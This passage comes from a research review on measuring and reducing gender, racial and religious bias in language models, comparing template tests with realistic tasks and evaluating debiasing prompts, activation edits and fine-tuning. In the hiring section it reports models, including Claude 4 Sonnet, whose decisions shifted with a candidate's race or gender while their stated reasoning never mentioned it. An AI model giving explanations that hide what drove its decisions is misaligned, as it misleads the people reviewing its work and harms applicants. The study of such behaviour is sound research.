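The average is 0.12. When the researchers used the short test to pick the least biased of the three Llama-2 sizes, the choice was right for three of the nine combinations of task and score, the number expected from guessing. When they used it to pick from all seven models, the choice was right for none. Guessing would average a little over one correct choice and would get none about a quarter of the time, so this result does not show that the short test is worse than chance.

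For skew and stereotype, Lum and colleagues also count the model with the lowest score as least biased, even when that score is negative. A model that writes almost only about women therefore ranks as less biased on skew than a balanced one.

Seven models are very few for this kind of comparison. A rank correlation among seven has to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and even a fairly useful short test would probably have fallen short of that. The 95% interval around a single correlation of 0.12 runs roughly from −0.7 to 0.8. Nine low or mixed results make a consistently strong relationship unlikely, but a moderate one remains possible, especially since all nine come from the same seven models, which belong to only two families.

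A further check partly avoids this problem because it compares 40 occupations instead of seven models. For the Llama-2 models, Lum and colleagues checked whether the occupations with the most male words in the short test also had the most male characters in the long texts, and found no such pattern. Correlations also stayed low when they averaged over ten wordings of each prompt. The short test's scores varied more across wordings than those of any long task, which fits the evidence that very short templates are unstable. The paper's first version (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) reached the same conclusion using a stereotype score from a pronoun puzzle.

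The long tasks hardly predicted each other either. Averaged over the three scores, the correlation was 0.04 between stories and personas, 0.06 between stories and exercises, and 0.18 between personas and exercises. A model that writes balanced bedtime stories may still write one-sided personas. For someone choosing a model, this matters at least as much as the failure of the short test, because replacing that test with one realistic task would not solve the problem.

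The study is narrower than its title suggests, covering only the association between occupations and two genders. The short test is crude, since "accountant is" isn't grammatical and "his" would seldom follow it. The long tasks also use templates with a slot for the occupation. They differ from the short test mainly in the length of the model's answer, so the results don't show how a model would respond to the varied requests that parents and teachers type. Lum and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't validate the tasks for realism.

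### More models and other kinds of bias

A much larger study suggests the same conclusion, though it compares benchmarks only with each other. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks of ability and safety and checked which benchmarks ranked the models similarly. Rankings on different bias benchmarks often agreed only weakly, and some were close to unrelated or reversed. The pattern held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after.

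Model rankings depended more on the design of the test than on the group it was about. Rankings for gender bias and racial bias within one benchmark were more alike than rankings for gender bias in two different benchmarks. Two tests of gender bias that rank models differently can't both be good predictors of the same realistic outcome. Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* that widely used methods rank the same models differently.

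Desai and colleagues also found that some bias scores partly measure reasoning ability. In one item from BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly, and both errors lower the accuracy score equally. Rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks, with an average correlation 0.15 higher (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

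Well-made benchmarks may agree only weakly because they test different behaviours. A model that refuses to guess who is strong may still predict unequal incomes for two groups.

Evidence about religion suggests that the gap between short answers and decisions isn't limited to gender and occupation. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested six models for anti-Muslim bias when they completed a text directly, when they reasoned first, and when they made decisions as agents. Scores for individual prompts had a rank correlation of 0.61 between direct completion and reasoning, but only 0.34 between direct completion and agent decisions. About 38% of the items with a large bias in the agent's decision rarely led to violent text in direct completion, so screening prompts by completion alone would have missed them.

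### Changing the place, year and audience

Another way to make a short test more like real use is to keep its items and vary the context around them. *Contextual StereoSet* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) puts a premise before each StereoSet item that gives a place, a year, a style of talk (such as gossip or a direct statement) and an audience that is either like or unlike the speaker. The stereotyped, anti-stereotyped and unrelated options stay the same. Basu and Chakraborty report 13 models, but their list of completed runs names 12.

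Six models were tested on 50 items, each placed in 360 contexts. All six chose the stereotype more often when the scene was set in 1990 instead of 2030. The increases ranged from 2.6 to 9.1 percentage points, and four were statistically significant. The largest shift from any change in context was 13.3 points, for DeepSeek v3.2, when the audience changed from similar to dissimilar.

That figure needs caution because it rests on 50 items. Two of the six models also took a larger test with fewer places and years. On the fill-in items, the shifts in percentage points were:

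| Change of context | Claude Haiku 4.5, 50 items | Claude Haiku 4.5, 1,847 items | Grok 4.1, 50 items | Grok 4.1, 1,847 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to dissimilar audience | +0.1 | −0.5 | +11.7 | −0.7 |
| 2030 to 1990 | +5.1 | +2.6 | +2.6 | +2.6 |
| Direct statement to gossip | +4.1 | +1.2 | +1.0 | +1.6 |

Grok's large audience effect disappeared on the bigger set, except for 6.5 points on items where the options are whole sentences. DeepSeek wasn't tested on the bigger set, so it isn't known whether its 13-point effect would hold there. The effect of the year held up better. It was significant for all eight models on the bigger set and reached 8.0 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 on the whole-sentence items. Gossip raised the stereotype rate in some models and lowered it in Llama and Mistral models.

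The smallest models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, chose the stereotype 34% to 37% of the time, close to the 33% expected from picking at random among three options. Adding a place and year to the premise lowered Llama 3.1 8B's rate by 16.6 points on the whole-sentence items, more than any change of audience did in any model. The model may simply have processed the longer premise poorly.

It is also unclear how far the scores measure bias. The model has to pick the option that "most people would consider typical", and a more stereotyped answer for 1990 than for 2030 could be a reasonable estimate of people's views in those years. Basu and Chakraborty accept that their test may measure knowledge of stereotypes, and they do not claim that it predicts harm. Their small hiring example has the same limit, because GPT-3.5 had to say whom most hiring managers would prefer. It chose a candidate from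 Howard University, a historically Black university, in 20% of cases set in 2024 and 2% of those set in 1985.

The contexts are also templates, and people rarely open a conversation by stating the country, the year and how similar the listener is. There is no paraphrase baseline, so some of the smaller shifts could come from the change in wording alone. Changing the syntax could shift predictions as much as changing the audience did. In an example about a witness to a minor crime, GPT-3.5 predicted a call to the police 13.2 points less often with a prompt in which a car "was broken into" than with one in which someone broke into it.

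### Rewriting templates in the language of a domain

If templates predict poorly because they don't sound like real text, rewriting them might help. Quiroga, Bravo-Marquez and Barriere (2025) tried this in *Adapting Bias Evaluation to Domain Contexts using Generative Models*. They gave a language model 15 real tweets or comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and asked it to rewrite a template in the same style. "[X] is angry" became "[X] is losing it fr" ("fr" means "for real"). They rewrote two older template sets, one for sentiment and one, by Dixon and colleagues, for toxicity.

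For comparison, they replaced the names in real tweets and comments that mention a person. They used 50 popular names from each of 38 countries. For each country, they calculated the difference between a classifier's average score for that country's names and the average over all countries, then checked whether templates and real text gave the same pattern.

The original templates sometimes matched real text poorly, with correlations as low as 0.49 for the sentiment set and 0.24 for the toxicity set. The rewritten templates came closer to real text for most classifiers, with the clearest gains on tweets. For gender, they also had a smaller average error in every comparison.

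This is the most encouraging result for anyone who wants to keep using templates, but its measure ignores the sign of the difference. If a classifier's average positive score is 0.199, a country whose names average 0.207 and one whose names average 0.191 get the same value. Templates that favour a nationality could therefore appear to match perfectly with tweets that disadvantage it by the same amount. A signed comparison would show whether this happened.

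Rewriting also reduces control over what the test sentences say. The average cosine similarity between original and rewritten sentences ranged from 0.51 to 0.72, depending on the language model and domain, so meanings may have drifted, and Quiroga and colleagues did not have people check them. Rewriting can also exaggerate the style. The smaller Llama model averaged 6.2 emojis per tweet, compared with 0.37 in real tweets and 0.38 in Mixtral's. The tests covered only sentiment and toxicity classifiers, so they don't show whether rewritten templates would better predict bias in a chatbot's advice.

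Other researchers write new questions instead of adapting old templates. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) describes a system that generates realistic, open-ended questions. One reason to prefer these to multiple choice is that a fixed answer can't easily show whether a model endorses a stereotype or only mentions it.

### Real prompts with a different name

OpenAI has a large stock of real requests, which most researchers lack. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) took the first messages of real ChatGPT conversations, kept their wording unchanged, and generated new replies as if the user had a different name. ChatGPT can store a user's name, so this cue does occur in practice.

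A language model then compared the replies and judged whether the difference reinforced a harmful stereotype, such as suggesting nursing to Mary and medicine to John. Random variation sometimes produces the opposite pair, so the researchers subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes. Human raters largely agreed with the model's judgements on gender, but less on race.

Across random English prompts, the rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for each of the six models, but it depended strongly on the task. GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2% when users asked for a story, while the other models stayed below 1% on every task. These models are old, and a low rate for names doesn't rule out larger effects from other cues. Still, the result shows how much an average over ordinary use can differ from a test built to provoke bias. Most requests give a stereotype little opportunity to appear, while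 a template score measures how the model behaves when the opportunity is there.

Bias measured with real prompts also depends on wording. "ECE" can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering, and for one request for 5 ECE project ideas, ChatGPT's choice of meaning varied with the user's name. The difference between names disappeared when the researchers changed "5" to "some".

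Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge the method's limits. They can replay only the first message, because a different first reply might have led the user to write something else. Swapping names also misses differences in how groups write and what they ask about. Other researchers can use the method, but they can't reproduce the result because the conversations are private.

### Real conversations as the cue

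In later studies, information about the user comes from the conversation itself, which is more realistic but gives the model a weak cue. Classifiers easily recognised a group that simulated users stated in a template, but Neplenbroek and colleagues found that models struggle to infer who the user is from real conversation histories. They also cite related work in which Llama 3.1 8B, asked to guess a user's race, mostly answered "White" unless the user had stated their race. Many template tests therefore measure how a model reacts when users explicitly state their group, which real users may seldom do.

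The cue used to signal a user's demographic group can change the conclusion about bias. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports this after comparing first names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels such as "Black male". *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) makes a similar comparison and treats conversations written by real people as the most realistic cue, because every conversation contains some trace of the user after the first message. Synthetic conversations may be a poor substitute because, according to work cited in that paper, language models overload the personas they write with racial markers and culturally coded language.

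In *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) argue that such disagreement should be expected because the cues differ in how explicit they are and in what else they convey. A name like María Quispe suggests both ethnicity and class to a Chilean reader. Separating the two would produce names that few people have, so Abeliuk and colleagues prefer to keep the natural combination and interpret any effect as a response to all of it. They also hold that a model's score for how it describes other people can't be used to measure how it treats its own user. For example, a model could pass every test about job applicants and still give vaguer career advice to women.

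### The limits of natural text as a standard

Natural text is an imperfect standard for judging templates because it covers groups unevenly. Quiroga and colleagues could use only 475 of 8,851 tweets and 1,101 of 20,000 Wikipedia comments, about 5% of each, even though all they needed was a person's name. *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs* (2025) used real conversations to check results from controlled prompts. It could test for a general difference between "us" and "them" this way, but explicitly gendered words for "them" were too rare in the conversations, so the comparison of genders had to rely on the controlled prompts.

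Swaps can also make natural text implausible, for instance when a common name from another country replaces a well-known singer's name in a tweet. Using unaltered text avoids this problem, but the topic then varies along with the group.

Even collections of real conversations can be partly artificial. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) used PRISM, a dataset of 8,011 conversations between 1,396 people and 21 models, to study how a user's phrasing affects the answers. Some of those conversations were unguided, but in the others the organisers had asked people to discuss either values or a controversial topic. The unguided set was too small to use alone, so the researchers used all three kinds and controlled for the kind of conversation and the model.

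Open-ended replies can differ in length, tone, vocabulary, content and factual accuracy, and a researcher who measures all of these will probably find some significant difference by chance. Abeliuk and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the measures before seeing the results. They also suggest keeping the request identical across users and varying only one or more cues that real users might give. OpenAI did something close to this with names.

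This design keeps much of a template's control without its artificial wording, but the result still applies only to the tasks tested. Lum and colleagues give the example of a teacher who worries about the balance of men and women in language exercises. That teacher would have to test the model on those exercises, since neither the short test nor the bedtime stories predicted the results for them.

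## Do current debiasing methods survive realistic prompts?

The simplest debiasing method is an anti-bias prompt, which instructs the model not to let group membership affect its answer. This can work on a short hiring test but fail when the prompt includes text a real employer would paste in. Corrections applied inside the model have had mixed results. One fitted on synthetic text worked on real résumés, while another failed when the applicant's details appeared as a bulleted list. For most other recent methods, the only evidence comes from further sets of test questions.

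### Adding a company's own text

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models whether a company should interview candidates for IT jobs. They presented each of between 111 and 120 real résumés under several identities, using names and pronouns that signal a Black or white man or woman. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions, which ranged from a one-line reminder of the law to a long statement on fair hiring. One instruction prohibits discrimination in favour of historically disadvantaged groups as well as against them.

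The realistic prompt added the employer's name, the job's locations and a long description of company culture from Meta's public careers page. That description is natural text, since people wrote it to attract applicants. The table shows the gap in interview rates in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions. A positive figure means the interview rate was higher for Black candidates.

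| Model | Simple prompt | With Meta's text |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.1 | 8.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 |

The instructions kept the racial gap small in the simple test, but Meta's text widened it in every model. Meta's text also shifted results in favour of women, though usually by less. Mistral favoured women by 6.8 points with Meta's text. GPT-4o favoured them by nearly 4 points even in the simple test, so the instructions had not fully removed the gender gap there.

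The test has no paraphrase baseline. But with Meta's text, all seven models favoured Black candidates under all four instructions. Random reactions to a change of wording are very unlikely to produce such a consistent result.

The simple prompt also left little room for a gap, because the models accepted most candidates. Mistral accepted 87% of candidates with the simple prompt and 40% with Meta's text. If a name's effect on the log-odds of a "yes" had stayed the same, Mistral's gap would have grown from 1.9 to about 4 points just because more decisions were close. It grew to 11.6, so Meta's text seems to have strengthened the bias as well. The high acceptance rate explains even less for Gemma-3 12B, because its small gap in the simple test favoured white candidates.

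Meta's careers page includes passages about diversity, which might have led the models to favour Black and female candidates. Karvonen and Marks deleted those passages and found gaps of similar size in the three commercial models. Text from Palantir for a job in Texas also produced gaps in the same direction. Karvonen and Marks don't identify the cause of the gaps.

The size of the gap also depended on the instruction. With Meta's text, Mistral's racial gap was 4 points under one instruction and 15 under another, so an employer who tried only the first would have thought the problem much smaller.

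The prompts were still simpler than real hiring. They specified "mid-level information technology roles" without the detailed job description a recruiter would normally have. The comparison also covered only Black and white candidates, and only men and women.

### Explanations that don't mention race or gender

Asking for one or two sentences of reasoning before the decision reduced the gap. Gemini's gap fell from 8.4 points to almost nothing. GPT-4o still favoured Black candidates by nearly 4 points, although Karvonen and Marks describe the bias as eliminated. When the prompt also included an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, Gemini's gap rose back to about 7 points, while GPT-4o's rose only to 4.6.

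Neither a keyword search nor a review by GPT-4o found any mention of race or gender in the models' explanations. The researchers also tested Claude 4 Sonnet with extended reasoning turned on, in a setting where Black and female candidates had interview rates 10 to 11 points higher. For 63 résumés, the decision changed with the candidate's identity, but the reasoning never mentioned that identity. In one case, Claude accepted Tamika Williams on the grounds that her military IT skills would transfer. It rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé, partly for lacking experience at modern technology companies. A manager who read only one of these explanations would have no reason to suspect bias.

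Written reasoning does reveal stereotypes in other tasks. *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (Luo, Maab and colleagues, 2025) examined a small reasoning model's wrong answers to BBQ questions. Annotators found an unsupported stereotype in 85% of 300 reasoning traces, and invented or irrelevant information in 74%. A likely reason for the difference is that BBQ questions compare two people from different groups, so the model can hardly reason without mentioning those groups. A résumé offers plenty of other reasons for either decision.

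### A correction fitted on synthetic text

Karvonen and Marks wanted something more reliable than instructions, so they changed the model's internal representations while it read the prompt. They used affine concept editing, which other researchers had applied to refusals. They fitted the edit on scenarios from a 2023 study by Tamkin and colleagues, for which a language model had written 116 paragraph-length descriptions of decisions on subjects such as hiring and credit. In these scenarios, names, pronouns or explicit statements signal the person's group.

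The correction takes four steps, which the researchers carried out separately for each layer of the model and for race and gender:

1. Average the layer's activations (the list of numbers it produces for each token) over all tokens in the texts about each group. This gives two averages, r₊ and r₋, for example for white and Black people.
2. Subtract one average from the other and divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, so that coordinates with very large values don't dominate:

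   d = (r₊ − r₋) / (σ + 0.0001).

   Dividing d by its own length gives a direction u of length 1.
3. Find the point halfway between the two groups along that direction:

   b = ½ (r₊ · u + r₋ · u).
4. Whenever the model reads or writes a token, move its activation v to that halfway point:

   v′ = v − Σ (v · u − b) u,

   where the sum has one term for race and one for gender.

In a layer with only two numbers, the group averages might be (10, 5) and (4, 3), which differ by (6, 2). If the standard deviations are 2 and 0.5, dividing by them gives (3, 4), and scaling that to length 1 gives u = (0.6, 0.8). The averages lie at 10 and 4.8 along u, with a midpoint of 7.4. An activation of (10, 5) therefore moves back by 2.6 to (8.44, 2.92), and one of (4, 3) moves forward by 2.6 to (5.56, 5.08).

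The halfway point matters in this example because ordinary projection would set both positions to zero, moving the first activation by 10 units instead of 2.6. In early trials, that kind of removal worked on Gemma-2 and Mistral, but the Gemma-3 models, whose activations are unusually large, could no longer give valid answers.

The example also shows that this edit erases the difference between the groups only partly. The two averages now have the same position along u, but 57% of the distance between them remains, because scaling by the standard deviations turned u away from the line that joins them. Unlike exact erasure methods, the formulas as printed therefore don't guarantee that a linear classifier can no longer identify the group. The evidence that the correction works comes from the models' decisions.

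### What the correction achieved, and its cost

After the correction, the average racial gap with Meta's text was at most 0.6 points in each of the four open models. (The commercial models don't give outsiders access to their activations.) The correction also worked with text from General Motors and a demand for top candidates. Without it, the average racial gaps in that setting were as large as 5.8 points.

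In a further test, the résumés had no names but listed membership of a college's alumni network. Two of the colleges, Howard and Morehouse, are historically Black, and the other two, Georgetown and Emory, have mostly white students. Mistral and Gemma-3 12B favoured candidates from the Black colleges by 7.6 points on average. After the correction, both models favoured candidates from the other colleges, Mistral by about 1 point and Gemma-3 12B by about 2. The colleges also differ in prestige and region, but the correction removes a direction associated with race, so its success suggests that race accounted for much of the gap.

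Karvonen and Marks report that, after correction, the average gap over the four instructions is below 2.5 points in every setting, but gaps in opposite directions cancel in these averages. Under one instruction, Gemma-3 12B favoured women by 3.6 points before the correction and 5.4 points after it. With 222 decisions for each gender, 5.4 points is 12 decisions, so some of the increase may be due to chance. Still, an employer would use only one instruction and could get a result like this.

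The correction also changed how many candidates the models accepted. With the simple prompt, acceptance rates moved by no more than 1.8 points. With Meta's text, Gemma-3 12B accepted 48% of white and 59% of Black candidates before the correction and 67% of both after it, so the correction raised acceptance for both groups as well as closing the gap. Mistral's rate for Black candidates instead fell from 46% to 33%, about the rate for white candidates.

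General ability fell only slightly in most models. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, accuracy dropped by 0.1 points for Mistral, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B.

### A correction that did not transfer

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, had obtained much less encouraging results with two small models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B. Their prompts describe a university or job applicant with a few facts, such as name, grade average, and number of clubs and recommendation letters. The name suggests whether the applicant is Asian, Black, Latino or white.

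Anti-bias prompts failed even on these short profiles. The bias score is 100 times the standard deviation of the four yes-or-no decisions that a profile receives under the four races, averaged over profiles. It is 0 if race never changes a decision and 50 if every profile succeeds for two races and fails for the other two. Telling Gemma not to discriminate raised its score on admissions from 13.5 to 19.6, and adding that discrimination is illegal and unethical raised it to 23.1. Saying that it was "very important" for race not to influence the decision lowered the score to 5.5, but Gemma then rejected nearly everyone. LLaMA accepted everyone under that instruction, which brought its score to 0 but made it useless for choosing applicants.

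These models are much smaller than those in the résumé study, which may explain why the instructions failed. The wording of the instructions and their place in the prompt also differed.

Nguyen and Tan then looked for a race subspace, a set of directions that carries the effect of race on the decision. Let H(t) be the model's representation of one applicant at the last token of the prompt, and H(s) that of another. They formed

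H′ = P⊥ H(t) + P H(s),

where P keeps the part of a representation inside the subspace and P⊥ keeps the rest. They adjusted the subspace until swapping that part had the same effect on the decision as swapping the applicants' names. In Gemma it did so for up to 85% of test pairs. To debias the model, they replaced each applicant's part inside the subspace with the average over applicants.

This reduced Gemma's bias score from 13.5 to 5.8 on admissions, and a subspace fitted on hiring reduced the hiring score from 8.6 to 5.3. The researchers then applied the admissions subspace to three new settings:

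| New setting for Gemma | Bias score | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring instead of admissions | 7.3 → 2.7 | 66% → 70% |
| Admissions, details in a bulleted list | 9.5 → 3.1 | 41% → 4% |
| Admissions, race stated outright | 22.3 → 4.8 | 54% → 74% |

Only the transfer to hiring succeeded. With the bulleted list, the score fell because Gemma rejected almost everyone. When the prompt stated the applicant's race, averaging the entire representation at that layer worked about as well as averaging only the part inside the subspace, so restricting the averaging to the subspace added little.

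Stating race in the prompt also reversed part of the bias. Gemma slightly favoured white applicants when only names signalled race, but when the prompt stated race, it accepted 19% of white applicants and between 57% and 71% of applicants from each of the other groups. A correction fitted on one kind of cue may therefore have to undo a different bias when the cue changes. In LLaMA, the admissions subspace did not meaningfully reduce bias in any new setting.

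### Why one correction transferred and the other did not

Karvonen and Marks knew of this failure and chose synthetic fitting text partly to see whether their own correction would generalise better. The two corrections differ in several ways at once, and both differ from the group classifier that Liang and colleagues fitted to GPT-2:

| | Correction for résumés | Race subspace | GPT-2 group classifier trained on templates |
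|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting text | 116 scenarios of about a paragraph | short profiles in one layout | ten sentence frames of a few words |
| Method | difference between group averages | subspace trained to change decisions | linear SVM trained to name the group |
| Size | one direction per attribute and layer | 500 of 2,048 dimensions | three weight vectors |
| Place in the model | every layer and token | one layer, last token | last layer, last token |
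| Model | 12 to 27 billion parameters | 2 billion parameters | smallest GPT-2 |
| New text | real résumés with company text | new task, layout or cue | pieces of natural sentences |
| Measure | gap in interview rates | differences in decisions, acceptance rate | accuracy of the group label |

The experiments support only a few firm conclusions. The race subspace still worked when the task changed from admissions to hiring, so Gemma's small size cannot fully explain the failure on the bulleted list. Changing the layout seems to have mattered more than changing the task, but the bulleted prompt also gave the university's acceptance rate as 20% instead of 1% and no longer told the model to "be very selective". For the résumé correction, the college test shows that directions fitted partly on names can work on another cue.

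The variety of the text used for fitting is a plausible but untested explanation. The quirks of individual texts may average out over 116 scenarios, as with the natural sentences used for SENT-DEBIAS, but they can't average out when there is only one layout. Nobody fitted both corrections on the same text, so the effect of variety can't be separated from the effect of the method.

The method itself could also be responsible. Difference in averages gives the fitting procedure little freedom to fit quirks, whereas the race subspace has 500 dimensions, all of which the researchers adjusted to reproduce decisions. Some of these may carry the applicant's qualifications or the decision itself. Averaging them would then erase legitimate differences between applicants, which would explain why almost nobody got in after the layout changed. This explanation is also untested, as are the effects of model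 size and of correcting every layer instead of one.

The success on résumés and the poor accuracy of the GPT-2 classifier are compatible, because the two studies measured different things. A correction can close the gap in decisions without finding everything the model represents about race, and Karvonen and Marks did not check whether a classifier could still recognise the group after the correction. A classifier that labels random pieces of sentences badly can still find a direction that matters for a decision. A direct test would fit the résumé correction on one scenario, then ten, then all 116, and measure the gap on the same résumés each time.

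### Prompts and fine-tuning on unfamiliar questions

Changing activations requires access to the model's internals, so most users depend on prompts or on models that someone else has fine-tuned. *BiasFreeBench* (Xu, He et al., 2025) compares both approaches on tests that were not used for training. Three of its fine-tuning methods train on StereoSet items whose options are whole sentences. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to write the anti-stereotyped sentence. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it to prefer that sentence to the stereotyped one. The task-vector method fine-tunes a copy of the model to be biased, then moves the original model's weights in the opposite direction.

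One unseen test used BBQ questions that don't give enough information to answer them. The other, FairMT-Bench, used five-turn dialogues that lead up to a question where bias may appear. Researchers built both for testing, but the dialogues are longer and allow free answers. The score is the percentage of responses that automatic judges classified as free of bias. The average starting score across six open models was 54.8% on BBQ and 72.2% on the dialogues. The table gives the average change in percentage points.

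| Method | BBQ | Dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt: beware of this type of bias | +9.1 | +19.8 |
| Prompt: review and revise your answer | +24.2 | +17.5 |
| Prompt: first rewrite the question to avoid bias | +29.2 | +4.9 |
| Prompt: think step by step to avoid bias | +30.6 | +24.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on StereoSet | −3.5 | +2.6 |
| DPO on StereoSet | +3.2 | +5.2 |
| Task vector from StereoSet | +16.5 | +1.4 |

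Prompts did far better than fine-tuning on StereoSet. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO changed accuracy on three general tests by at most 2 points in the four models Xu and colleagues checked. The task vector did well on BBQ but lowered scores by 11 to 23 points on a reading test and by 13 to 34 points on a test of everyday cause and effect. Its success also depended on the model, and on the dialogues it lowered one reasoning model's score by 18 points.

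The BBQ scores overstate how well the prompts reduce bias. None of the questions in this version has an answer, so a model that always says "I can't tell" scores 100. The score also counts anti-stereotyped answers as unbiased, so a model choosing between the two people at random would score about 50, and several models started near that level. The prompt offered only the two people as options and asked the model to pick one, so much of the gain may come from encouraging the model to refuse to pick. Luo and colleagues warn of this problem, so they also use questions that do have an answer.

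Asking a model to correct itself looks much worse on tests that require definite answers. *Self-Debias* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on four open models and eight benchmarks, six of fairness and two of general reasoning. Each model's average score fell, by between 6.5 and 13.5 points. Qwen3-8B's BBQ score fell only from 95.2 to 91.0, but its score for judging toxic comments fell from 72.4 to 20.6. The researchers observed that models often refused to answer or rewrote their answers incoherently, which would explain such a large drop better than increased prejudice would.

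A model trained on 20,000 examples of biased reasoning and its correction averaged 81.7, compared with 77.5 for Qwen3-8B, and no longer lost points when asked to revise its answers. But part of that advantage came from general reasoning. On a school science test, the trained model was 9.4 points ahead, more than on most of the fairness tests.

A prompt can also reduce the amount of bias without changing its pattern. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) used WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences in which a pronoun may refer to either of two occupations. They measured bias from the probabilities that a model gave to the two occupations, then asked the same model, without retraining it, to choose between them. For Llama 3 70B, the average difference between male and female pronouns fell from 22.0 to 9.9 percentage points, and accuracy on the unambiguous sentences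 rose from 96.5% to 98.0%. For Falcon 40B, the difference fell only slightly, from 29.5 to 28.2 points.

The occupations with the strongest bias before prompting still had the strongest bias afterwards. The correlation was at least 0.94 in every model, and it stayed at 0.90 or above when the researchers varied the number and content of worked examples in the prompt. None of the several debiasing prompts they tried worked consistently across models, tasks and groups.

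Sivakumar and colleagues used the same sentences and the same bias measure before and after prompting, so the high correlation they found shows that bias persists when the form of the question changes. It provides little evidence about new text, so it need not conflict with Lum and colleagues' finding that short tests predicted longer tasks poorly.

### Learning to answer "unknown"

Fine-tuning on BBQ can teach a model to withhold answers even when the text provides them. *Open-DeBias* (Rani, Singh and colleagues, 2025) added small trainable modules to two older language models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, and trained the modules on 2,500 BBQ questions about five kinds of bias. DeBERTa then answered at least 91% of the remaining BBQ questions correctly in every category, including the kinds of bias it had not trained on.

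For a less familiar test, they took captions that people had written for a collection of photographs and had Google's Gemini write questions about them. The captions were not written to test bias, so this comes closer to natural text than the other fine-tuning tests do, although the questions are synthetic. Some have an answer in the caption, and for the rest the right answer is "unknown". These are the percentages that the BBQ-trained models answered correctly:

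| Subject of the question | DeBERTa, answer missing | DeBERTa, answer given | RoBERTa, answer missing | RoBERTa, answer given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 40 | 67 | 97 | 0 |
| Race | 93 | 77 | 100 | 28 |
| Family status | 81 | 81 | 100 | 0 |
| Physical appearance | 78 | 98 | 63 | 83 |

RoBERTa had learned to answer "unknown" to nearly every question about gender or family status, even when the caption described a man holding a baby. Before this training, it had answered half of the answerable gender questions correctly. Its overall accuracy on gender still rose from 26% to 48%, because it now got almost all the unanswerable questions right. DeBERTa transferred better, but its accuracy on gender rose only from 42% to 54%.

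The comparison with an untrained model also exaggerates the effect of debiasing. In another experiment, Rani and colleagues trained the modules on captions and included a version of DeBERTa that had been trained only on ordinary exam questions. On questions about race, the original model scored 12%, the exam-trained version 88% and the debiased version 92%. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning to answer questions.

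Their remaining transfer tests used established benchmarks. A multilingual model trained on the English BBQ questions averaged 84% on a Korean version, though the questions were largely of the same kind. RoBERTa's combined score on StereoSet stayed at 61. On CrowS-Pairs, which compares pairs of more and less stereotyped sentences, its average distance from the unbiased score of 50 fell from 17.6 to 9.8 points.

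### Teaching a procedure instead of an answer

Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Debias It Yourself*, tried to avoid this dependence on one type of question by teaching models a procedure. They adapted five exercises that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people. In one, the model turns its attention from the group to the individual, collects details about that person, and adjusts its first judgement. The training set contained 500 synthetic examples in which a language model applied one of these exercises to a biased statement, plus 100 general instructions.

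The tests were five existing bias benchmarks, including BBQ, StereoSet and WinoBias. None uses natural text, but their questions look different from the training examples. The best results came from having the model write an answer and then revise it using one of the exercises. This approach ranked first among all the methods on Llama-3.1-8B when combined with training, and on the two larger models without the extra training. Training alone brought only modest gains, so most of the improvement on these benchmarks came from instructions given when the model was used.

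In their best cases, Raj and colleagues report an average bias of 2% at 90% accuracy on reasoning tests, and a reduction of 14.8 percentage points for kinds of bias left out of the training examples. Reasoning accuracy generally stayed close to the original model's, though a worked example in the prompt sometimes lowered it. The contrast with Feng and colleagues suggests that detailed instructions for revising an answer may work where a general request to remove bias fails, but this is a guess because the two studies used different models and scoring.

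Luo and colleagues also found that a more specific request helped. They asked reasoning models to check their own reasoning for repeated stereotypes and for invented or irrelevant details. They report less bias with equal or better accuracy on BBQ and StereoSet, and fewer stereotyped continuations of sentence openings from Wikipedia. The Wikipedia experiment is one of the few tests of a debiasing prompt that start from natural text.

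Evidence about the newest models is scarce. The only model from 2026 in these debiasing experiments is Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, which Raj and colleagues tested on benchmark questions. The hiring results come from models released in 2024 and 2025, and companies can now use much stronger ones. The gaps in interview rates could be smaller or larger in those models, and the internal correction would need to be refitted for each one.
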